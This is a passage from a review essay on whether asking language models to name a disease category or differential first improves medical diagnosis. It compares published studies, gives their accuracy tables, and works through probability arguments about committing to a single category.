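The three weaker models in the table did much better when they worked down from a category, while GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse, diagnosing about 13 fewer of the 511 notes correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the prompts differed. The smallest model's score of 7.0% may partly reflect trouble with a long list of similar names. When the models received no list, even GPT-4 Turbo scored only 7.4%, which the researchers attribute largely to inconsistent wording of the diagnoses.

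Adding the criteria improved the diagnoses of only one model, Llama 3 70B, but it improved the explanations more. By the strictest measure, the share of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations that matched the physicians' rose from 21.0% to 27.3%, which is still low. For one note about a patient with bleeding in the brain, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right category, stroke, but then treated a brief loss of vision as proof of a blocked artery and the visible blood clot in the brain as a minor clue.

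The criteria also made GPT-4 Turbo more likely to stop before a final diagnosis when evidence was missing. The physicians had added one observation, such as a positive sputum culture for bacterial pneumonia, to each of 73 notes that lacked the evidence needed for the final diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran these notes again without the additions. Without criteria, GPT-4 Turbo reached the recorded diagnosis in 24 notes and stopped before a final diagnosis in 7. With criteria, it reached the recorded diagnosis in 19 and stopped early in 13. Some of the correct answers had poor support, such as a cough as evidence for bacterial pneumonia. A doctor might well prefer the model that stopped, but stopping counts as a mistake in the accuracy score.

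GPT-4 Turbo's first choice of category was wrong for about a fifth of the notes, and no later step could correct these errors. The researchers tried giving the models their earlier steps to revise, but even GPT-4 did not follow the instructions to do so well.

### Comparisons with other prompts

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of asking for categories first, because the existing comparisons all change something else as well. Isolating it would mean giving the same model the same patients twice, with prompts that differed only in the category step. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation in Brazilian Portuguese, has a suitable comparison prompt. It is zero-shot and asks the model to list possible diseases, weigh the evidence for and against each, and eliminate the less likely ones. Adding one line about parent categories would make it a category-first prompt.

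The closest test of a prompt that works all the way down from broad categories to specific ones concerns ICD coding. In *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models*, Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues (2023) compared a plain prompt with a tree search for assigning codes to 250 case notes, both without solved examples. The plain prompt told the model to act as a clinical coder and give the appropriate codes. The tree search started with the ICD-10 chapters and asked the model which ones the note mentioned. It then opened every chapter the model selected and repeated the question at each level until no branches were left.

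The researchers scored both methods by macro-F1 and micro-F1. Macro-F1 gives every code equal weight, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. Micro-F1 pools all the code assignments, so common diseases largely determine the score.

| Model | Macro-F1, plain prompt | Macro-F1, tree search | Micro-F1, plain prompt | Micro-F1, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.193 | 0.138 |
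| GPT-3.5 | 0.136 | 0.208 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.064 |

As in DiReCT, the weaker models gained more. GPT-4 improved on rare codes but did worse overall because the tree search, which keeps every plausible branch, added many wrong codes while finding more of the correct ones (33% instead of 24%). In one note, it assigned both mononucleosis with complications and mononucleosis without them. Even so, GPT-4 missed many correct branches as it moved down the tree, finding 84% of the correct chapters but only 50% of the correct groups one level below.

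Unlike the plain prompt, the tree search gave the model the official description of each code. That alone could explain much of the benefit for rare codes, which a model is less likely to have memorised. DiReCT has a similar problem, since its trees broke a long list of options into short ones. Both results are consistent with the idea that a weak model does better with a few options at a time, so they do not show that thinking about categories improves a diagnosis. Coding is also easier than diagnosis in one respect, because the coder looks for conditions that the note mentions and does not have to work out an unknown disease.

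*Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* tested a two-step prompt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on quiz cases from a radiology journal. Its baseline was ordinary zero-shot chain-of-thought, which is also the right comparison for a category-first prompt. In the two-step version, the model first sorted the case into patient history and imaging findings, then made its diagnosis. The first diagnosis was right in 60.6% of cases, against 56.5% for the baseline (p = 0.042), and the correct answer was among the top three in 70.5%, against 66.5%. When the model worked from its own summary alone, its first diagnosis was right in 56.3% of cases, no better than the baseline. These results modestly support step 1 of the category-first prompt, provided that the model still has the original text. They do not test reasoning from disease categories, because the two headings sort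 only information about the patient.

Sun and colleagues reported a large gain in psychiatric diagnosis from training models, rather than prompting them, to work through categories. They trained two versions of each of two small models on psychiatric cases. One version learned to give the diagnosis directly. The other learned from written reasoning that matched the symptoms to a category, proposed disorders within it and then compared them. On 712 hospital records, the larger model named the correct disorder 64.5% of the time when trained on this reasoning and 47.4% when trained to answer directly, while the smaller model scored 62.8% and 42.6%. The reasoning drew on diagnostic criteria that psychiatrists had helped to compile. The models may have benefited from those criteria, or from learning to write any reasoning at all.

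In one example from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give both a category and a disorder. It went straight from the symptoms to a disorder, then worked out which category that disorder belonged to, so the category didn't help it choose the disorder. This is harder to do when the prompt requires the model to write the category before naming any disease. A reasoning model could still do it in its hidden reasoning, where the prompt has less control over the order.

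Another psychiatric test, *PsychBench* (2025), found that structured reasoning prompts made models perform worse. It used 300 hospital cases and required models to choose among 77 subtypes of mental disorder. When a prompt had the models analyse the patient against the ICD-10 criteria before diagnosing, their accuracy on the main diagnosis fell. A similar reasoning prompt for choosing medicines reduced agreement with the psychiatrists' first choice from 10.65% to 9.15%. The diagnostic prompt was not category-first, since the criteria belong to specific disorders, but the result suggests that reasoning that looks more clinical is not necessarily more accurate.

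Rare diseases would be an obvious test for prompts that ask for categories first, because a model is unlikely to name the right disease straight away. The prompts in *RareBench* (2024) do not ask for categories. The plain version asks for the ten most likely diagnoses, and the chain-of-thought version adds only "Let us think step by step".

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MSDIAGNOSIS*, also used hospital records, from 12 departments in China, to test steps that follow the course of an admission. They asked for a primary diagnosis, then a differential, then a final diagnosis. For GPT-4o mini, replacing a prompt that contained one solved example with chain-of-thought raised the F1 score for the primary diagnosis from 31.0 to 33.8 and for the final diagnosis from 28.9 to 31.3, but lowered it for the differential from 10.1 to 7.1. A category-first prompt is meant to improve the differential,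 so it would be useful to know whether a category step could reverse that loss.

### Where the imitation of clinicians stops

A category-first prompt copies how clinicians organise their ideas, but not how they gather facts. In most tests the model receives the whole case at once, after someone has decided which questions to ask, what to examine and which results to include. If the knee patient's record mentions a swollen calf, a doctor probably looked for it because a clot was already a possibility. NEOMYCIN, despite its limits, used its current hypotheses to select questions, such as whether the patient had a stiff neck or a fever.

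Some researchers give the model the information in stages. The prompt in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* has the model give three possible diagnoses from the history before supplying the test results. This is closer to a consultation, but the model still does not choose the tests. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by having 15 models play the doctor and question a simulated patient. It gives partial credit when a model names the right family of diseases but the wrong subtype.

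Castagnari, Muyama and Coulet (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Supporting the Differential Diagnosis of Anemia*, compared showing a model all of a patient's test results with letting it request one result at a time until it was ready to diagnose one of several types of anaemia. Both prompts contained a solved example and a set of diagnostic rules, so this was not a zero-shot test.

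With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 was right for 92.8% of the 250 patients when it saw all 17 features and 98.4% when it chose its own tests, a difference of 14 patients. When choosing, it needed about four steps per patient and could request only features in the decision tree behind the rules. Accuracy may have improved because the full set of features included distractions such as cholesterol and copper. Without chain-of-thought, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 74.0% when it chose its own tests. Llama 3's accuracy fell even with chain-of-thought, from 72.5% to 61.4%.

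The researchers generated synthetic patients from the same decision tree that supplied the rules in the prompt, so a model that followed the rules perfectly would have scored 100%. Real patients are harder to diagnose, partly because doctors aren't given a list of the only tests worth ordering.

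## Why naming a category first can improve or spoil the answer

Few studies have tested the category step directly, so probability is a useful guide to its expected effect. Once the model has written a category, that category influences every later token. A correct category narrows the search for a diagnosis, while a wrong one can mislead the model much as a false finding in the patient's record would.

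### Adding up the categories or picking one

Let *x* be the case, *c* a category and *d* a diagnosis. The probability of the diagnosis is then

p(d | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(d | c, x)

where Σ_c means "add up over all the categories". Each term multiplies the probability of a category by the probability of the diagnosis if that category is right. The table applies this to the knee patient with invented numbers. It puts each disease in only one category, so each diagnosis needs only one multiplication.

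| Category | Probability of category | Diagnosis | Probability within category | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and vessels | 0.40 | Pulmonary embolism | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| | | Heart attack | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| | | Others | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lungs and airways | 0.50 | Pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| | | Collapsed lung | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | | Others | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | Strained muscle | 0.60 | 0.06 |
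| | | Others | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Pulmonary embolism is the most likely diagnosis (0.28), but "lungs and airways" is the most likely category because it contains several fairly plausible diseases. A model that considers only that category will choose the most likely disease in it, pneumonia (0.25). If it keeps the top two categories, it will compare pneumonia with embolism and choose embolism.

Committing to a category makes the first answer only three percentage points less likely to be correct. It does more harm to the list of possible diagnoses, because a list of lung diseases omits embolism however long it gets and has at most a 50% chance of containing the right diagnosis. The rough threshold at the start of the report justifies a scan for any chance of embolism above 1 in 200, and this patient's chance is 56 times that.

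Running the prompt several times is another way to avoid committing. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a single written chain as making a high-certainty choice at each decision, and notes that sampling several chains adds exploration. For the knee patient, however, asking for two categories in one prompt takes much less computation. If the model drew both the category and the disease at random in proportion to their probabilities, embolism would come up in 28% of runs and pneumonia in 25%, and it would take more than a thousand runs to determine reliably which was more frequent. If the model drew the category at random but always took the likeliest disease within it, pneumonia would win the vote over embolism by 50% to 40%.

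### When the category step pays for itself

Suppose a prompt never revises its category, and a wrong category always leads to a wrong diagnosis. Its overall accuracy is then its category accuracy multiplied by its accuracy within the right category. It beats a direct answer only if

accuracy within the right category > direct accuracy ÷ category accuracy

If a model is right 70% of the time when it answers directly and finds the right category 90% of the time, naming the category first helps only if it then picks the right diagnosis from the correct category more than about 78% of the time (0.70 ÷ 0.90). If it found the right category 70% of the time or less, the category step could not improve the result, even if the model always picked the right diagnosis from a correct category. Broad categories are easier to get right but leave more diagnoses to choose from, so redrawing them usually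 makes one step more accurate and the other less accurate.

The threshold falls if the model sometimes recovers from a wrong category. It would be about 0.76 if the model recovered in 20% of those cases. Reasoning models can recover from early mistakes, but how often depends on the mistake. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model nearly complete solutions to competition maths problems as its first step. The model answered correctly 94.8% of the time when the solution was correct, and 28.5% when the researchers had changed the result by 1 or 10. In a separate test of eight reasoning models with flawed first steps, accuracy fell by at most 11.4%.

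Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, provide measured figures for the break-even rule, though not from medicine. They had GPT-4o mini sort 1,800 abstracts of scientific papers into 7 fields and 136 topics, and 1,800 Amazon reviews into three levels of product categories, the most specific of which had 309 labels. One zero-shot prompt listed only the most specific labels. Another method asked for one level at a time, starting with the broadest, in separate requests. A third listed every full path, such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease", and had the model write one out, so that it named the category first with all the options in the prompt. None of the prompts asked for written reasoning. The table gives the percentage correct.

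| Prompt | Papers: field | Papers: topic, if field right | Papers: topic | Reviews: broadest level | Reviews: most specific level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific labels only | 67.7 | 58.1 | 39.3 | 63.7 | 25.7 |
| One level at a time | 61.6 | 65.2 | 40.5 | 84.7 | 43.6 |
| Full paths | 62.7 | 60.1 | 40.1 | 81.7 | 49.1 |

For the papers, when the model chose the field first, it was less accurate on the field but more accurate on the topic within it. Topic accuracy within the field had to reach 63.8% (39.3 ÷ 61.6) to break even, and it reached 65.2%. The overall gain was about 22 papers out of 1,800, which could easily be chance. For the reviews, both category-first methods did far better than the list of specific labels, and the full paths did best. Seeing the whole category tree may therefore matter more than working down it one level at a time.

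Naming a category first can also make answers much worse. In *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), three models choosing from a list of 232 logical fallacies were right 42–44% of the time. When they had to decide first whether the fallacy was formal or informal, then choose a subgroup, and then the fallacy itself, they were right only 25–26% of the time. The scoring was stricter, because all three levels had to be correct, but the models also rarely revised an earlier choice, although they were allowed to.

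Requiring a model to check its choices may work better than just allowing it to. *HCRE* (2026) describes a system that classifies how two things mentioned in different documents are related, and that verifies its choice at each level before moving down. With verification, correct choices rose from 35% to 73% at the top level and from 28% to 55% at the fourth. These results don't show how far early mistakes carry through a medical diagnosis, which would need to be tested on clinical cases.

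### Why small steps can beat one big one

If all of a model's probabilities were accurate, its direct estimate of p(d | x) would equal the sum over categories, and naming a category first would not improve the answer. Intermediate steps can help only if the model is better at the small steps than at the single large one.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proposed a reason why that might be so. Documents tend to cover a few closely related things. An article on France names its capital, and an article on Paris describes the climate there, but few articles on France mention the climate of its capital. A model asked about that climate may therefore do better if it first writes "Paris". In general, if *B* carries all the influence of *A* on *C*, then

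P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

and a model can estimate both terms on the right even if it has rarely seen *A* and *C* together. For the knee patient, *A* could be the operation, *B* a clot in a leg vein and *C* an embolism.

To test the idea, they created ten artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. They trained a small language model on a million samples from each network. Each sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and for 25 pairs of strongly related variables, the two never appeared in the same sample. The model then had to predict one variable in such a pair from the other, either immediately or after writing values for other variables it chose.

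The intermediate variables made predictions much more accurate, but only when the clusters in the training data matched the real connections. They made little difference when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once, and irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. Direct prediction was already almost perfect for pairs that had often appeared together in training. When the model failed, its estimates moved towards the value's overall frequency, regardless of the evidence. The equivalent in diagnosis would be guessing a common disease with little regard for the patient.

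These results suggest that step-by-step prompting should help most with unusual combinations of findings. A model may not need any steps to connect an embolism with a recent knee replacement, because the association is in textbooks. Prystawski and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to zero-shot prompting, but their experiment has two limits as evidence about a category-first prompt. They averaged ten sampled chains for each prediction, and the error was high with only a few, whereas a user normally gets one reply. They also left abstract concepts to future work. "A clot in a leg vein" links the operation to the embolism, while "disease of the heart and vessels" is a vaguer name for the answer. The theory therefore gives more direct support for asking how findings connect than for asking for a category. A category could still help if medical texts discuss the diseases in it together,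 as a textbook chapter does.

Later work has supported the idea that models can combine separately learned steps, but has also found that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. With written steps, it scored 91.8% on tasks that combined three operations and 22.3% on tasks that combined nine. Without written steps, it scored 10.9% and 0.7%. The researchers prove that errors at individual steps can add up along the chain. The drop was steeper than independent errors would produce, since the three-operation score would then imply about 77% on nine operations. Training on three-operation examples raised the nine-operation score to 79.3%.

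A category-first prompt has only a few steps, so the reliability of each step matters more than the number of steps. Liang and colleagues also found that average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when they stopped the model from restating the current string and the remaining operations at each step. A diagnostic pipeline could lose accuracy in a similar way if it passes the category to the next request without the patient's findings.

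Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* that, in general, the error of a step-by-step answer is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the final question if all the earlier steps were correct. The second is the difference made by following its own steps instead. This second part can be very large even for a model whose individual answers are almost right, if a tiny change in an early answer leads to a very different next question. The prompts in *ASCENT* mostly test the first part, because they supply a physician's reasoning up to the previous stage.

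Committing to one category creates that kind of instability. In the knee patient's table, moving 0.06 of probability from the lungs to the heart and vessels would reverse the order of the two categories. A program that considers only the top category would then list entirely different diseases, while one that keeps both would list the same diseases as before and still rank embolism first.

### Asking for a general concept first

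Step-back prompting is the best-known general technique that resembles a category-first prompt. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Take a Step Back*. The model first states the general concept or principle behind a question, then uses it to answer. One of the paper's examples asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume increases eightfold. The model first states the ideal gas law, in which pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume, then applies it to find that the pressure falls to a quarter.

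Their prompts included one solved example, so the method was not zero-shot. They compared it with a plain question and with zero-shot chain-of-thought on high-school science questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model and subject | Plain question | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, physics | 66.4 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
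| PaLM-2L, chemistry | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, physics | 51.9 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, chemistry | 55.7 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.6 |

Every model did much better than with a plain question, but adding "Let's think step by step" alone gave GPT-4 nearly all of its gain. In physics, PaLM-2L had little trouble stating the principle, since over 90% of its remaining errors came after that step.

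Choosing a disease category is probably harder than recalling a physical principle. In DiReCT, GPT-4 Turbo chose the wrong category for about a fifth of the notes. A category can also exclude the right answer, whereas a physical principle adds information without ruling anything out. The success of step-back prompting is therefore stronger evidence for prompts that ask for relevant medical principles than for prompts that ask for a category.

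Researchers have since tried versions without solved examples and have trained models to write better abstractions. *RAISE* (2025) uses a zero-shot version as a baseline for scientific questions. One prompt asks for the principles, and another has the model follow them. *RLAD* (2025) trains one model to write abstractions that help another solve the problem. Across 37 subjects outside mathematics, adding an abstraction improved on standard prompting by 18.0% on average, and by 30.0% with the best abstraction for each. The 30.0% figure is optimistic because a user would not know in advance which abstraction was best. These abstractions also include step-by-step procedures and warnings against particular approaches, which are much more specific than the name of a category.

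A reasoning model may name the category too late to affect its diagnosis. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that such models typically switch from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before their reasoning ends, often in a single step. The remaining steps do not change that answer's probability. If the model has already settled on pneumonia in its hidden reasoning, writing "lungs and airways" at the top of its visible reply is unlikely to change the diagnosis.

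### A better first answer or a wider list

A category-first prompt could improve the first diagnosis or produce a list that covers more kinds of disease, but these two benefits can conflict. In the knee patient's table, the three most likely diagnoses are embolism, pneumonia and a collapsed lung, and together they have a 68% chance of including the right one. A list of the most likely disease from each category would replace the collapsed lung, which is urgent, with a strained muscle. It would cover more categories, but its chance of including the right diagnosis would fall to 59%.

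Adding variety for its own sake makes a list of diagnoses worse if the model's probabilities are accurate, but it can help when they are wrong. Suppose the model fails to account for the patient's knee operation and assigns embolism a very low probability. Its five most likely diagnoses might all be lung diseases, while a request for at least one disease of the heart and vessels might add embolism to the list. The first answer would still be wrong, so top-1 accuracy would not change, but a doctor reading the list would see the correct diagnosis.

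*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* compares prompts for diagnosing mouth diseases, and whether human experts or the model ranked higher depended on the measure. The experts' first diagnosis was right in 61% of cases, compared with 55% for the model with a chain-of-thought prompt, which did not ask for categories. When any of the first three suggestions counted, the model was right in 82% of cases and the experts in 76%. Both gaps could be due to chance, since the study found no overall difference in accuracy between the methods.

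## What step-by-step prompting adds on exam questions and case reports

Exam questions and published case reports are convenient for testing prompts because each one has a known answer. Since 2022, researchers have used them to compare step-by-step prompts with plainer ones, with mostly disappointing results. Telling a model to reason first changes many individual answers but barely changes average accuracy. The larger gains and losses come from experiments that changed something in addition to the step-by-step instruction. None of the prompts in these comparisons asked for broad categories, but several asked for a differential diagnosis before the answer, which is the nearest equivalent.

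### Zero-shot cues on exam questions

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, applied zero-shot chain-of-thought to medicine soon after its invention. They tested text-davinci-002, which had improved so much at school maths with the same instruction, on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 1,000 from Indian medical entrance exams, and 500 that ask for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract. The table shows the percentage correct for a direct answer and for five cues, all without solved examples.

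| Prompt | US licensing exam | Indian entrance exams | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46.0 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| Think step by step | 47.1 | 40.8 | 60.0 |
| Think step by step like a medical expert | 46.8 | 43.3 | 59.8 |
| Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | 46.0 | 38.8 | 66.2 |
| Differentiate step by step like a medical expert | 45.6 | 37.1 | 58.0 |
| Derive the differential diagnosis | 45.1 | 42.1 | 55.6 |

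The original cue raised accuracy on the US exam by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. On the Indian exam and the research abstracts, every cue did worse than asking for a direct answer. The Indian questions average only 13 words and tend to test recall, so they often require little reasoning. The US questions average 117 words and usually describe a patient, so there is more to reason about. The research abstracts test reading more than diagnosis.

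The last row of the table, the cue asking for the differential diagnosis, is the most relevant to a category-first prompt. Liévin and colleagues chose their cues by trying 29 of them on 100 practice questions. This cue tied for first place with 48% correct, against 40% for "Let's think step by step" and 39% for a direct answer. On the full US exam, it came last of the five. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 29 cues is likely to have benefited from chance. Anyone who tunes a diagnostic prompt on a few dozen cases runs the same risk.

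The differential cue also suits only some exam questions. One question is about which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia and a fever. The correct answer is a chromosomal abnormality. When prompted to derive a differential, the model tried to diagnose the cause of the fever, which the question didn't require. It listed the findings, concluded that infection was the likely cause, and then chose the boy's age as the answer.

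A physician on the team read 50 of the model's explanations, 34 of which had led to wrong answers. In 47% of those 34, the model never narrowed the options to one. A multiple-choice exam gives no credit for a shortlist, even one that would help a clinician.

### Asking for a differential first

A differential can also guide a doctor's questions, and the biggest early gain came from using it that way. Wu, Chen and Chen (2023), in *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning*, had text-davinci-003 interview patients that the same model played from a script. Their method, DR-CoT, was few-shot, and both its prompt and the ordinary one contained two solved conversations. In the DR-CoT conversations, the doctor summarised the evidence and ranked the possible diseases before each new question.

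DR-CoT improved accuracy by 15% among 200 patients with a cough, the complaint in both examples. The gain reached 18% in tests with breathlessness and a runny nose, so the model was not just copying diseases from the examples. A physician compared the questions in 40 cases without knowing which prompt had produced them, and preferred those from DR-CoT in 35. This is consistent with the idea that the list helped by directing the interview, much as NEOMYCIN's hypotheses did.

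The task was easier than a real consultation. The prompt listed the 49 possible diseases, and the interview lasted at most eight turns. A physician with access to that list wrote the differentials in the examples, which included Ebola for a patient with a cough and a sore throat. The gain therefore reflects some expert guidance as well as the instruction to reason.

When a model receives the whole case at once, a differential can't improve the questions it asks, and most of the benefit disappears. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) removed the answer options from 518 US exam questions about diagnosis, so that models had to name the disease themselves. They compared an ordinary step-by-step prompt with four that imitated different ways clinicians reason. Each prompt included the same two solved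 cases, with the reasoning written in that prompt's style, so none was zero-shot.

In one solved case, which closely resembles the knee patient's, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless shortly after hip surgery and has small red spots on her chest. The ordinary example goes directly from these findings to a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks blood vessels. The differential example first lists pulmonary embolism, fat embolism, heart attack, blood loss, a severe allergic reaction and a drug reaction, then settles on fat embolism because of the spots. The list mixes heart, blood and immune causes without naming any category.

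| Style of reasoning | GPT-3.5, % correct | GPT-4, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46 | 76 |
| Intuitive: match findings to a disease | 48 | 77 |
| Differential: list diseases, then choose | 38 | 78 |
| Analytic: explain the bodily mechanism | 40 | 78 |
| Bayesian: update a probability with each finding | 42 | 72 |

For GPT-3.5, listing a differential first clearly lowered accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 3.4 to 14 points. For GPT-4, the 2-point gain could easily be chance. GPT-4 also answered 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and was right in 38% with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential (p = 0.09). The interval for that difference, from 11.4 points worse to 2.1 points better, is consistent with a real loss but not with much gain. This is somewhat surprising, since a doctor would most want a differential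 for hard cases.

The table has no row for a prompt without reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 31% without examples or an instruction to reason, but the rise from there to 46% combines the effects of two changes, which the study cannot separate.

Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why GPT-4 did not benefit. It may reason so differently from people that human strategies do not help it. It may have settled on a diagnosis first and then written it up in the requested style. Or it may already have extracted all it could from the written case. The last explanation seems less likely for the journal cases, since GPT-4 got most of those diagnoses wrong.

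During prompt development, GPT-3.5 did better on 95 practice questions when the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps, and when it used a single strategy rather than several combined. This is a reason for caution about category-first prompting, which specifies its steps and combines categories, a differential and a weighing of evidence. The finding may not hold for newer models, which follow complicated instructions much better, but it gives no reason to assume that more clinical structure is better.

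The written reasoning may still help doctors check an answer. Among 100 of GPT-4's explanations, Savage and colleagues found false logic in 65% of those with wrong answers and 18% of those with right ones. If the model were right 78% of the time, about 11% of answers whose explanations had no visible error would be wrong, half the overall error rate of 22%. But about half of the answers with flawed explanations would be right, so a doctor who rejected them all would discard many correct diagnoses. The doctor would also need the time and knowledge to spot the errors.

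The evidence for having the model organise the findings is slightly better than the evidence for having it list diseases. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 radiology quiz cases with two zero-shot prompts. The ordinary prompt already told the model to go step by step from a differential to the most likely diagnosis. The other had it first summarise the findings under a dozen headings, such as family history and vital signs, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

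In one case, a patient with a recurrent rash had inflammation in the brain. With the ordinary prompt, the model diagnosed Behçet's disease, an inflammatory condition that can affect the brain, and did not list the correct answer, Sweet's syndrome. After the summary, it put Sweet's syndrome first and noted that the patient lacked the ulcers typical of Behçet's. Overall, the summary corrected 27 wrong first diagnoses but made 14 correct ones wrong. The reported p-value is 0.042, but an exact version of the same test would give about 0.06, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. The model reasoned step by step under every prompt, so the study does not isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning.

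### Prompts that change several things at once

Some later studies report much larger effects, but from prompts that differ in several ways. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, used 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the model had to choose from a list every disease that the history and examination could not exclude. The researchers compared a basic prompt with MedPrompt, a published recipe that has three parts:

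1. The model writes step-by-step reasoning for a set of training cases.
2. Three of those cases, with their reasoning, go into the prompt as solved examples. They can be the cases most similar to the new one or a random choice.
3. The model answers several times with the options in a different order, and a program combines the answers.

GPT-4o's score on the differential fell from 68.6% to 59.2% with similar examples and 56.9% with random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 62.3% to 47.6% with similar examples, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed within about 2.5 points of its starting score of 69.9%. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that imposed reasoning may override effective habits that a model learned in training. The experiment can't confirm this, because the solved examples or the combining of answers might equally have caused the drop. To isolate the effect of chain-of-thought, the researchers would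 have needed to add only the reasoning and keep the examples and the number of answers the same.

The way they divided the cases also put step-by-step reasoning at a disadvantage against the basic prompt. They first ran every case with "Let's think step by step", then put the cases the model got right into the training set and used most of the others as the test set. The test set therefore consisted largely of cases on which step-by-step reasoning had already failed once. They did not filter the cases in a similar way using the basic prompt's results.

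A third difficulty is that the score measures only the share of the correct diseases that the model selected, with no penalty for wrong selections. If six of ten listed diseases are correct, a model that selects all ten scores 100%, while one that selects only four, all correct, scores 67%. A prompt that makes a model more selective would therefore lower its score if the model dropped even a few correct diseases, however many wrong ones it also dropped. F1, which does penalize wrong selections, would have shown whether GPT-4o was reasoning worse or only choosing fewer diseases.

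The same prompting method also improved the choice of diagnostic tests. Gemini's score rose from 46.5% to 71.5% and GPT-4o's from 24.8% to 36.9%, both with similar examples. These gains, like the losses, can't automatically be attributed to step-by-step reasoning. The samples were also small, since only 21 of the 36 cases included a question about tests.

### The same questions with and without the instruction

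Cleaner comparisons change only the instruction to reason, and they show why average scores can mislead. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) compares direct and step-by-step answers from MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions. The step-by-step prompt appears to have been zero-shot. With it, 750 answers went from right to wrong and 512 went from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 5.7 percentage points, even though the result changed on 30% of the questions. The excess of losses over gains is very unlikely to be due to chance.

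In one of the failures, the patient had organophosphate poisoning, which pesticides can cause. The model recognised the poison and named atropine as the antidote, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. The paper attributes such failures to wordy reasoning that lets errors accumulate, and points out that 90.7% of the explanations in the failed cases were longer than 500 characters. However, 500 characters is only about 80 words, and most step-by-step answers would exceed that whether they were right or wrong. The contradictions the paper found in 25.6% of these cases are better evidence of faulty reasoning.

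Combining answers from different prompts can improve accuracy. When Liévin and colleagues took a vote among the answers from their direct prompt and five cues, accuracy on the US exam rose to 50.0%, about 3 points above the best single prompt. On the other two sets, the vote did worse than a direct answer. Voting also produced their best exam result with Codex, a related OpenAI model, though that test was not zero-shot. With five solved examples, Codex scored 56.6% without written reasoning and 56.2% with it. A vote among 100 step-by-step answers scored 60.2%, just enough to pass. Most users ask for only one answer, and there the reasoning brought no gain. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.1% on the same exam with five examples, so the earlier scores are now mainly of historical interest.

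The most recent comparison on diagnostic cases, *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models with a plain zero-shot prompt and a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt as baselines for a more elaborate system. The models had to name a single diagnosis without a list of options. The cases came from three sources: hospital patients with one of four abdominal diseases, published case reports, and emergency department records. Five small models answered 80 to 100 cases from each source, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini answered about 50. The researchers ran everything three times, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each diagnosis matched the recorded one. The table gives the average percentage correct over the three sources.

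| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.1 | 37.6 | +0.5 |
| m1 7B | 35.2 | 34.6 | −0.6 |
| MedReason 8B | 25.5 | 24.4 | −1.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 34.1 | 34.5 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.9 | 48.7 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.7 | 48.5 | −2.2 |

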